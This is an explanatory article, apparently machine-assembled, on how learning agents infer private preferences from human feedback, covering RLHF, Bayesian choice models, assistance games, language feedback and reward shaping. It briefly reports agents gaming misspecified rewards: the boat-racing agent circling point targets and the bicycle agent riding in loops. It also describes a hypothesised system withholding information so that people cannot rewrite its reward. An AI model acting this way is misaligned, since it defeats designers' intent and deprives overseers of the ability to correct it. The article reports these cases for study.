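# Information asymmetry between feedback providers and learning agents

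## What does the feedback provider know that the learning agent does not, and why?

An information asymmetry exists when the feedback provider knows something about the task that the learning agent does not. For example, a traveller who uses a program to book flights knows that she likes one airline and will pay a little extra to avoid stops. The program has a list of flights and a record of the ones she took, and it has to infer enough about her tastes from that record to book her next trip well.

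The traveller is the feedback provider, the person whose demonstrations, comparisons, rewards, corrections or answers train the agent. In other cases the provider may be a program or another model. The booking program is the learning agent, the system that changes its behaviour in response. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built an experimental game around this case in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They describe each flight by eight numbers, for features such as carrier and price, and the traveller's private preferences, written θ (theta), by eight weights, one per feature. A flight's value to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

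The program has a belief about θ instead of θ itself. This belief is a probability distribution over θ's possible values, which the program updates by Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose the program starts with equal odds that the traveller cares mainly about the airline or mainly about price, and she then takes a JetBlue flight that costs more than the others. If a traveller who cares mainly about the airline would do this 90% of the time, and one who cares mainly about price 30% of the time, the probability that she cares mainly about the airline rises from 50% to 75%. Her choice still leaves much uncertain, because someone who prefers expensive flights would have made it too. Lin and colleagues point out that her words can reduce this uncertainty, since the airline probably mattered more if she asks for "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight".

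### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, and the action is what it does there. The reward function assigns a number to each step, depending on the state, the action and what follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most expected reward from every state.

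Immediate reward can mislead when one choice limits the next, as when a traveller books a journey with a connection. Say the cheap first flight is worth 5 to her but lands late, so the best onward flight left is worth only 1. The more expensive first flight is worth 3 and leaves time for an onward flight worth 6. The value of the starting state, V*, is the total reward she can expect from there if every choice is optimal, which here is 9. An action's advantage, A*, is the best total she can expect after taking it, minus V*. The cheap flight's advantage is 6 − 9 = −3, and the more expensive flight's is 0, the most any action can have. These definitions follow *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). They matter because a person giving feedback might be reacting to the immediate rewards, 5 and 3, or to the best totals, 6 and 9.

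For most tasks worth automating, nobody can write down the reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from people's judgements. A feedback provider compares two attempts by the agent, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a chatbot, and marks the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, so that its scores predict those marks, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to earn high scores. In the versions that *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes, these two steps alternate. The agent gathers experience under the current reward model, the provider compares some of it, and the new comparisons are used to update the model. The policy has access only to the reward model's estimate of the provider's preferences.

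### Four things a provider may know

Besides tastes like the traveller's, a provider may know the optimal policy, hidden facts about the situation, or the correct answer to a problem. It is easy to mistakenly assume that a provider who knows one of these things also knows the others.

A diner who cannot cook still knows what she likes. If she tastes two soups and picks one, her choice is good evidence about her preferences. Her own attempt at cooking would be very bad evidence about how to make soup. If she burned the onions, an agent that took her for an expert might conclude that she likes them burnt.

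The cook is in the opposite position. He can carry out any order as well as anyone, but he doesn't know whether this diner wants her soup salted until she orders. A policy is optimal only relative to some reward function, so being able to serve every taste doesn't tell him which taste she has. An agent can also act optimally without knowing why the action is right. An assistant who has learned to put her employer on the nine o'clock flight makes the correct booking every time, but she may never find out whether he cares about the hour, the airline or the lounge.

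Facts about the situation are another separate kind of knowledge. An airline's dispatcher knows that the nine o'clock aircraft has a fault, but nothing about the employer's preferences. The employer hates delays and boards only because he is unaware of the fault. A program that assumed he knew about it would wrongly learn that he does not mind waiting.

The fourth kind is the easiest to automate. An examiner with an answer key can mark a proof-based calculation right or wrong without being able to do it, while a mathematician with an excellent method still has to work out the answer. Similarly, a program that compares a language model's final answer with a stored solution can score an attempt but cannot demonstrate a better one.

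This knowledge helps the agent only if the feedback conveys it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes two extremes. An agent can't learn from feedback that conveys nothing useful about the problem, however much the provider knows, but it can solve the problem in two steps if the feedback names the optimal action. Most real feedback is somewhere in between. For example, a bare preference between two flights shows which one was preferred but not why.

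### Why designers arrange training this way

In the flight case the designer has little choice, since the tastes belong to the traveller. Mitnick (2006), in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, recalls that the economist Stephen Ross used the name "ice cream cone problem" for having to pick what someone else wants without knowing her preferences. Ross thought the problem essentially could not be solved without more information about those preferences. Mitnick answered that people get such information indirectly, from norms and other social sources. A booking program can do something similar by starting from what other travellers chose. The claim that preferences exist only in the person is therefore too strong if it means that nobody else has any evidence about them, though the person does have the last word.

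People may also have preferences that they can't fully convey. In Lin and colleagues' game, some players tried to describe their whole reward function in one message, but the trade-offs between features remained ambiguous. A message like "cheap, and few stops" doesn't specify how many dollars avoiding a stop is worth. Some people are also still learning what they like or how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier models of imperfect humans assumed that people's policies were fixed over time.

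A more general reason for relying on feedback is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not have specified. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives a well-known example. OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing video game, and the agent learned to circle targets that gave points and never finished the race. Nobody had thought to rule this out, but anyone watching could have said that the agent was not racing. The paper treats such gaps as routine and compares them to gaps in contracts. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Designers, like people who draft contracts, cannot think of every circumstance, do not always find it worth the effort to try, and sometimes know what they want but have no technique for building it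 in.

Judging behaviour is easier than specifying it only when the judge can see and understand what matters. People can recognise the boat's failure because it is visible on the screen. The traveller can tell that she dislikes the flight she was offered, but not that the program missed a better fare, because she never saw that fare. Knox and colleagues assume in their model that people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour when they see it, but concede that this will be less true where the person has less expertise.

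Some knowledge is available only during training. For example, a driving simulator can provide the exact position of a pedestrian behind a parked van, and exercises can come with solutions. Researchers call this privileged information when a teacher uses it but the agent must act without it. It is easy to supply, but its usefulness depends on whether the agent can act well without it.

One reason theorists assume that one party is fully informed is that it simplifies planning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies what is now often called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot earn the same reward and only the human knows the reward parameters θ. In a general cooperative problem where each actor has private observations, a planner must account for everything each actor might have seen. Finding the best joint plan is then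 NEXP-complete, which makes it infeasible in practice for all but small cases. Because θ is the only private information in an assistance game, a planner can treat the human and robot as a single decision-maker facing one hidden quantity. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

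That is a large reduction, but the remaining problem can still be very hard. In the flight game, which has eight weights with five possible values each, there are 390,625 possible θs for every state of the world. The result also describes the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and real users and their software don't coordinate that way. It is a good reason to study the fully informed human first, but it isn't evidence that actual people are fully informed.

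### Simulated providers

Researchers also have no direct way to check whether a method works with a real person. If a program infers that the traveller values a nonstop flight at $80, they have no list of her true weights to compare this with. One solution is to replace her with a program whose preferences the researchers have written. Lee and colleagues took this approach in B-Pref, a benchmark published in 2021, partly because testing every candidate algorithm on real people was too slow.

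Each B-Pref task already has a reward function. The simulated teacher can see it, and the learning agent cannot. The teacher gets two short clips of the agent's behaviour, A and B, adds up the reward in each to get R(A) and R(B), and prefers A with probability

exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))).

This is noisily rational choice, in which the teacher picks better options more often. The constant β sets how reliable the teacher is. With β at zero it picks at random, and with infinite β it always picks the clip with more reward. After training, the researchers score the agent by dividing the reward it earned by the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the true reward function. A score of 1 would mean that the agent lost no reward by learning from comparisons.

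Earlier work had mostly used the perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues added five flawed teachers, each differing from the perfect one in a single way. One chose with β = 1, one gave the wrong label 10% of the time, one put more weight on the end of each clip, one skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour, and one declared near-ties equal. They tested two leading algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with teachers whose labels were correct, but often did poorly with the β = 1 teacher and the teacher with the 10% error rate. On the harder walking task, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect teacher, which labelled every pair.

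The reward models in these experiments assumed a teacher with β = 1, so they correctly described how the β = 1 teacher made choices. With a limited number of comparisons, that was often not enough.

The weakness of simulated teachers is that they have only the information the researcher chose to give them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work on preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with human participants other than the authors. In the paper's experiments, people often gave different ratings to behaviours that earned similar amounts of the environment's reward, while simulated raters did not. Some of that difference could be noise, but the paper's explanation seems plausible to me: people also cared about things that the environment's reward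 leaves out. The paper's method still worked with human ratings, so results from simulation can carry over to people, but I would still want to see that shown for each method.

### Found, created and assumed

A real traveller already has tastes that the agent doesn't know. The flight game creates this asymmetry by design, as B-Pref does, but with human players. Lin and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them up. The researchers drew each of the eight weights at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and showed them only to the player acting as the user. These users wrote 2,568 messages over 813 games.

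This gives the researchers a true θ to check against, along with real human language. But the users read their preferences off a screen, so they could not be unsure of them. Lin and colleagues also held out the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation, in which the two players understood each other best, so the results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) later reused the messages. It first simulated a provider that knew exactly which features mattered, then used the players' own descriptions, which a language model parsed into features.

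Designers sometimes hide information from a learner to improve its performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 2015 experiment in which a neural network classified examples from a new setting better when the training method hid which setting each example came from. Otherwise, the network would have relied on differences between examples that did not apply in the new setting.

An asymmetry can also exist only in the agent's model of the provider. Knox and colleagues give an example in which each step subtracts one point. Two two-step clips both total −2, but the agent makes only optimal moves in one and only bad moves in the other. The standard model, which *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes as always basing preferences on outcomes, predicts that a person will be indifferent between them. If she prefers the clip with the optimal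 moves, an agent using this model has to treat her choice as chance or revise its estimate of the rewards. Knox and colleagues' alternative model assumes she knows which moves were optimal, so it predicts her choice. The agent can therefore learn different things from the same choice, depending on what the designer assumed she knew, and that assumption can be false.

### The economist's principal and agent

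Economists have studied a similar relationship since the 1970s, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee. *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016), a background text for that year's economics prize, explains that delegation is difficult when the parties' interests conflict and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. If employees always acted in both parties' best interest, a fixed salary would be enough.

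The booking program has no interests of its own, such as a salary, to bargain over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that misalignment in AI arises entirely from the information asymmetry, since a designer who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, agrees that an artificial agent has no inherent values to conflict with ours, but treats a badly specified objective and a lack of information as separate problems. Even with a perfect objective, he argues, people may be unable to monitor or verify what the system does. The two positions are closer than they look, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are describing the agent's ignorance of θ, while LaCroix is describing people's ignorance of what the agent is doing.

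Shared interests also remove the benefit of secrecy. Maskin and Tirole (1990) showed in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* that a principal whose private information does not directly affect the agent's payoff generically does strictly better than she would if the agent knew it. In an assistance game, by contrast, both parties earn the same reward, so the traveller would do at least as well by revealing θ if she could do so without time or effort.

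That depends on the interests really being shared, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that they are shared only in principle. Once a system has a stated reward function that differs from what people want, it can act against them by pursuing that function. If it predicts that they may rewrite the function, it might even withhold information to prevent the change. The agent is then the better-informed party, as economists usually assume. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents will have access to information that their human principals lack, which leaves those principals vulnerable. For example, the booking program may have searched hundreds of fares that the traveller will never see, even if it knows nothing of her tastes.

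## How can an agent infer private preferences from feedback?

The booking program can learn the traveller's tastes by treating what she does as evidence about θ. It starts with a prior, its belief about θ before it has seen her do anything, which might come from other travellers' bookings. It also needs a model of how a traveller with any given θ would respond. After she responds, the program uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, multiplying the probability of each θ by the chance that someone with that θ would have responded the same way, then rescaling the results to add up to one. It can then book the flight with the highest expected value under the updated belief.

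Most of the assumptions are in the model of her responses. In the earlier JetBlue example, the chances of 90% and 30% were invented. Noisily rational choice gives a way to calculate them from θ. If C is the set of options and r_θ(c) is what option c is worth to someone with preferences θ, she picks c with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is B-Pref's formula for a simulated teacher, extended from two clips to any number of options, and β again sets how reliable she is.

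*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies this formula. Suppose a designer knows only that a person's choices earn, on average, a reward within some margin of the best available. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the formula describes the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

### How much one choice should count

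Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the traveller values flight A one unit more than flight B, and under the second, she values B one unit more than A. With β = 1, she picks A with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, if the first hypothesis is true and 0.27 if the second is. If she picks A, the probability the program assigns to the first hypothesis rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

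Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so three choices of A bring the odds to 20 to 1 and the belief to 0.95. If the program had assumed β = 5, a single choice would have multiplied the odds by e⁵, about 148, and raised the belief to 0.993.

Overestimating the traveller's reliability therefore makes the program overconfident. If her true β is 1, she picks the flight she likes less 27% of the time, and each time a program that assumes β = 5 assigns 99.3% probability to the wrong hypothesis. More data helps only slowly, and after three choices the program still assigns at least 99.3% probability to the wrong hypothesis about 18% of the time.

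Overestimating β matters when the program has a safer option. Suppose flights A and B are each worth 1 to a traveller who prefers them and 0 to one who doesn't, while a third flight is worth 0.8 to both. After the traveller chooses A once, a program that assumes β = 1 calculates an expected value of 0.73 for A, so it books the third flight. A program that assumes β = 5 calculates 0.993 and books A, although A is really worth 0.73 on average. If the assumed β is too low, the program keeps booking the safe flight for someone who has already made her tastes clear.

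An infinite β turns each choice into a hard constraint. The program rules out every θ under which another option was better, so if the traveller mistakenly chooses a worse option even once, it permanently rules out her true θ.

The formula also treats her mistakes as random, but some mistakes are systematic. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes it again, then goes home wishing he had eaten less. A host who used Bayes' rule with β = 1 would have become more certain with every bowl that the guest wanted more chips.

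Exact updating is often impossible in practice because there are too many possible reward functions to sum over. Engineers instead approximate the belief or keep only the reward function that best fits the feedback. The usual reward model in RLHF is a single best fit. Its scores don't show how many other reward functions would have fitted almost as well, so training on them doesn't make the policy more cautious where the reward is uncertain.

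### Treating other behaviour as a choice

People give feedback in many ways besides picking between flights. Jeon and colleagues noticed that the same formula covers most of them, provided the designer can specify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for. They call this kind of feedback a reward-rational choice. Often nobody lists the options. For example, someone who demonstrates a path implicitly rejects every other path she could have shown.

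In the running example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. The robot doesn't know how much its owner cares about staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal.

| Feedback | What the owner chose from | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | Going on the rug isn't good. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. |
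| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | Going on the rug isn't good, nor is dirtying it, and reaching the goal isn't bad. |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | Much the same about the rug, but nothing about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there. |
| Switch-off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Stopping here is better than carrying on. |
| Words, such as "Avoid the rug" | Other instructions she could have given | Paths that avoid the rug are better on average than the paths other instructions would allow. |

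A reward function scores paths, so the method has to convert corrections and presses of the off switch into paths. A push moves the robot at one point, and the method bends the rest of the path smoothly to pass through the new position. It treats a press of the switch as the path so far followed by standing still. Suppose that carrying on has a reward of 2 if the rug is an old one and −2 if it is an heirloom, and standing still has a reward of 0 either way. With β = 1, one press of the switch raises the probability of an heirloom from 0.5 to 0.88, but it doesn't show which way the robot should go instead.

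Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat punishment as a sign that the owner preferred the path she expected over the one she saw. A robot that treated praise as an absolute score would misunderstand an owner who praises a clumsy attempt because the last one was worse.

When a robot has several kinds of feedback, it can multiply their probabilities, as long as each depends only on the reward function and not on the others. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback is itself a choice. An owner who hits the off switch when she could have nudged the robot probably thinks the situation is serious.

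These inferences depend on knowing which options the person had. If the traveller books a connecting flight because the nonstop was full, a program that treats the nonstop as available will conclude that she likes connections. *IncVNM* (2026), a system for recommending products, similarly assumes that a shopper considered every product on the page. It infers that she prefers each product she clicks to the next one she clicks, and the last one she clicks to all those she didn't click. Three clicks on a page of ten products thus yield nine comparisons, seven of them with products she may not have seen.

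The scheme also doesn't specify what the provider is judging. A provider who knows the optimal policy might compare two clips by how far each falls short of that policy, rather than by the rewards in each clip.

### When several reward functions fit the same feedback

Even a lot of feedback rarely identifies a single θ. Adding 10 to the value of every flight leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every value while halving β. Both changes are harmless when the program only has to rank flights, because the order stays the same. They could matter if the program had to weigh one traveller's satisfaction against another's.

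Ambiguity about features is more serious. More bookings like the traveller's expensive JetBlue flight would never show whether she likes JetBlue or expensive flights. This doesn't matter while the two features go together. But when the program has to choose between a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive one on another airline, the two hypotheses lead to different bookings, and its past success doesn't help it choose.

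Jeon and colleagues also treat a handwritten reward function as a choice the designer made because it produced good behaviour in the training environments. Many other reward functions would have produced similar behaviour there. If none of the training rooms had a wet floor, the robot can learn very little about wet floors from the designer's choice and should remain uncertain about them.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* gives an exact test for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For each policy, the agent calculates the most reward that policy could lose, compared with the best policy, under any hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If this worst-case loss is zero for some policy, that policy is optimal under every remaining hypothesis, and the agent can stop investigating. The assistant with the nine o'clock flight can stop if booking it is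 the best choice under every explanation she can think of.

When the hypotheses disagree, the agent can ask a question that separates them, or let the person say which one is right. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that takes the second approach. Each time the person chooses between two options, the system shows her a few statements of what it would infer from that choice, and she confirms or edits them. Her answers set the centre of the prior over θ, and the system then fits θ using both this prior and her choices.

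An agent can also infer the wrong preferences because it never considered the feature that mattered. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven attributes of AI responses and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The seven attributes did not include length, formatting or refusal language. Yet among responses to the same prompt, these features were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as Chen's text-based measures of the seven attributes. An agent that could use only those seven to explain the ratings might mistake an effect of length for an effect of one of them.

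### What an agent can learn from words

Words can remove some of this ambiguity, because a person can name the feature she cares about. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied how an agent could use whatever people choose to say. They paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a game. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see each shape's value, and she sent the learner chat messages between rounds. The researchers used these games to build and test three artificial learners.

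The basic method scores how positive each message is and identifies the features it is about. It then looks for the reward weights that best explain the scores. "Good job" is about what the robot just did, so the relevant features are those of the shapes it collected. "Top left would have been better" is about the shapes in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" is about yellow.

The last of these messages gets a score of −16. The agent's prior for each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and the agent assumes that scores have a noise variance of 0.5. Bayes' rule therefore moves its estimate for yellow to −16 × 25/25.5, or about −15.7, which is already outside the range of the true weights. The small noise variance, much like a high β, makes the agent treat feedback as almost fully reliable. Sumers and colleagues chose the noise variance by searching for the value that worked best,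 so it doesn't measure how reliable the teachers were.

The first learner took messages literally and missed what people implied. A teacher who types "pink circles" probably means pink circles are good, but the words themselves are neutral. The second learner, which the paper calls pragmatic, treated neutral messages as positive. It also lowered its estimates for features the teacher left out, assuming she would have mentioned them if they were worth collecting. The third was a small neural network that learned to predict reward weights from the recorded games.

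Another 148 people then taught these learners live. The pragmatic learner averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the literal learner 34.7%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, helped somewhat by seeing their own scores, which the artificial learners did not see. The pragmatic learner's result is impressive, but the game was easy for it. Simple text matching could find the features because the shapes and colours had obvious names, and because teachers referred to a cluster of objects whenever they said where the robot should have gone.

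Descriptions helped the pragmatic learner most. Sumers and colleagues gave it one kind of message at a time and tested it on 100 other levels. It scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with messages about what it should have done instead. Human teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

### Instructions and descriptions

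An instruction can still be the better choice when only one decision matters. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated an expert helping a novice pick mushrooms. The expert can see the three mushrooms in the first patch but can't see later patches. She can tell the novice which mushroom to pick or describe a feature, for example by saying that blue mushrooms are worth −2.

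The expert chooses her words to maximise the reward the novice will earn over H patches, which is the reward from the visible patch plus H − 1 times the average reward from an unknown one. If H is 1, she often gives an instruction or exaggerates a description, since only the novice's current choice matters. When H was more than 2, the simulated experts used only descriptions. Knowing the value of blue helps the novice in any patch with blue mushrooms, whereas an instruction to pick a particular mushroom helps only in patches that contain it.

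The novice can infer what the expert knows from what she says. If she tells him to pick a particular mushroom, he can infer that its features are probably good. This works best if he knows how far ahead she was thinking. When the expert cared only about the first patch but the novice assumed she was thinking further ahead, he generalised too much and did worse than a novice who took her literally. Having him infer both the rewards and how far ahead she was thinking reduced this risk. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether real experts choose their words this way.

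Even a plain instruction requires some inference. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. The robot can rule out this reading by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given, since someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The agent can infer even more when people choose their words or demonstrations to teach it.

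### Learning a reward the agent never observes

None of the feedback in the mushroom example includes how much reward the novice earned. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* shows when an agent can learn from such feedback. In its model, the agent repeatedly acts and gets a text response but never sees the reward. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each describing the whole problem, such as "she likes JetBlue and hates stops".

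The paper's guarantee requires four conditions. The true hypothesis must be in the set. The agent must be able to work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies, and to check whether a response is consistent with a hypothesis. The feedback must also be unbiased, which here means that the true hypothesis fits the responses at least as well on average as any other.

The consistency check can rule out hypotheses without establishing which one is true. The paper gives the example of an agent guessing the tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent guesses heads and the response is "match", it can rule out only 0. A response like "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails" would narrow the possibilities faster than just "right" or "wrong".

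The paper's algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the responses badly. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the best action under the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward. The paper proves that HELiX's total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the transfer eluder dimension, a measure of how hard the problem is, to be finite. This is roughly the longest series of actions in which the agent can still be badly wrong about each new action's reward after getting feedback on all the earlier ones.

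By this measure, richer feedback can make learning much easier. Suppose a solution has five steps, with ten candidates for each step. If the agent is told only whether the whole attempt is right, the difficulty scales with the number of combinations, which is 100,000. If it is also told which step went wrong first, the difficulty scales with 10 × 5 = 50. If someone corrects that step, the difficulty scales with the number of steps, which is five. If someone shows the whole solution, the difficulty no longer depends on the number of steps.

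The paper also tested HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper, using an older language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to propose and score the hypotheses. HELiX earned more reward than prompting the same model to reason and then act. This supports the algorithm, but the hypotheses in these games are about definite facts, so the results don't show whether people's remarks about their own tastes are unbiased. The guest with the chips, for example, might have praised the host's generosity all evening out of politeness.

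### Words compared with clicks and choices

Recommendation systems have traditionally relied on what people click, buy and rate. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared these signals with what people write. They represented users' preferences in three ways: a record of which users had interacted with which items, free-form text profiles of what each user likes, and a table of features that a language model extracted from those profiles. Collaborative filtering, the usual method for the first, recommends what people with similar histories liked.

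For users with little history, predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering, and they stayed competitive as the histories grew. The table kept most of the text's predictive power. Cruz and colleagues argue that people form preferences over the features of items rather than the items themselves, which would explain why a few sentences can be as predictive as many clicks. Combining all three representations gave the best predictions, so the clicks apparently contained something that the text didn't. Sanner (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, had already found language models competitive with collaborative filtering for users with little history, using a dataset collected for the purpose.

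*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people communicated their preferences to an AI better on average by making choices than by describing what they wanted. After seeing some of a person's choices, the AI predicted their other choices about as well as a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, which was right 75% of the time. As few as two well-selected choices could be as informative as a written statement. Choices may have worked better because attitudes to risk are hard to put into words. Few people could say how large a chance of winning would make up for a smaller prize, though most can say which airline they prefer.

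Chen's results are mixed on whether people's stated priorities match their ratings. People who said an attribute mattered to them favoured responses from models that other people considered strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text measures of it. An agent that used those measures to follow someone's stated priorities could therefore still serve her badly. No kind of personal information improved predictions of people's choices by more than 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points.

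An agent that learns from words also has to turn them into numbers. In a study by Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, participants described their tastes in roles they might be assigned, and a language model converted each description directly into utilities. Eichelbeck et al. (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, used interviews to set a prior for people looking for rental housing. Weights that a language model specified directly did worse than a fixed prior that ignored the interview, but using the model to build a probabilistically weighted prior gave 25% better accuracy in predicting which of two homes a person would prefer.

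## What changes when the provider also knows the optimal policy?

A traveller can recognise the flight she likes without knowing how to plan a good journey. A provider who also knows the optimal policy can judge each of the agent's moves before seeing its consequences. This can make learning much faster, but the agent has to interpret each judgement as an assessment of the move, not as a reward for making it.

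A robot is in a corridor, five steps from its goal. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, and the task ends when it reaches the goal. Walking straight there gives a total reward of −5. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps, because the robot has to undo it, so a route with one such mistake gives a total of −7.

### From delayed reward to immediate guidance

The robot earns −1 for every step, whichever way it goes, so it can't tell a good step from a bad one until it has reached the goal. Even then, it has to work out which steps helped. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each position. After every step, it revises the estimate for the action it just took, using its estimates for the next position. Knowledge of the goal therefore spreads backwards through the corridor over repeated attempts. This doesn't take long with five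 steps, but it can with thousands.

A provider who knows the rewards and the optimal policy can calculate V*, the best total available from each position. At a distance of d steps from the goal, V* is −d. She can use these values to reward the robot for improving its position, through a method called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ from r to

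r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In the corridor γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

Suppose the provider uses V* as the potential. From five steps away, a step towards the goal now scores −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0, and a step away scores −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2. These are the advantages, A*, of the two actions. The robot can see which step is better as soon as it has tried both.

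The new scores don't change which route is best. Over a whole route, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the goal and the starting position remain. They add 0 − (−5) = 5 to every route from the same start. The direct route's total rises from −5 to 0, and the total for the route with one mistake rises from −7 to −2. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended their result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve this set.

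Other bonuses for progress lack this guarantee. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this because the agent loses as much when it moves away as it gained by moving closer.

The guarantee holds even if the provider's potentials are wrong. Suppose she reverses the directions by setting Φ to d instead of −d. A step towards the goal now scores −2 and a step away scores 0. The direct route still has the better total, −10 against −12 for the route with one mistake. If the corridor has a far end, a robot that maximises its total score will eventually learn to walk to the goal, though the scores will mislead it at first. A robot that always takes the step with the best immediate score will walk away from the goal and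 never come back. Immediate guidance therefore saves the agent from having to look ahead only if the provider knows the optimal policy.

### Why train an agent if the best policy is already known?

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that an agent with the exact advantage of each action can just take the action with the highest one, and that any further reinforcement learning wastes computation and experience.

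Outside such examples, people who know the optimal policy rarely have it in a form they can hand over. A driving instructor can tell when a learner should have braked, but she could not write down what to do at every junction, so the learner has to generalise from the moments the instructor comments on. An expert may also be too slow or too expensive to consult during the task. A planning program that needs a minute to choose each action is too slow to steer a car, though it can label training examples overnight. Sometimes the expert's choices depend on information the agent will lack when it acts, which causes separate problems if the agent copies them.

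Exact values are also unnecessary for shaping. A designer who knows only roughly how far each position is from the goal can use that estimate as the potential. The agent learns faster if the estimate is good and slower if it is bad, but the optimal policy stays the same either way.

### Two models of what people compare

Most people couldn't calculate V* for a robot, but they may still have a sense of it when they compare two clips. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in clip A and two steps away in clip B.

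Both clips have a partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip, of −2, so the standard model again predicts an even split. The alternative model from Knox and colleagues uses regret, which is how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour from the same starting state. When moves have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

Clip A has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and clip B has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If a clip's worth is its negative regret, the choice formula with β = 1 predicts people will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. Regret also equals the negated sum of the clip's advantages. Clip B contains two steps away, each with an advantage of −2.

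The partial return and regret models can also make opposite predictions. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car avoids a crash by scraping along the wall. The first clip ends just before the impact, so it contains no penalty, while the second contains a small one for the scrape. The first clip is therefore better by partial return, but the second is better by regret because its driver made the right moves and ended up safe.

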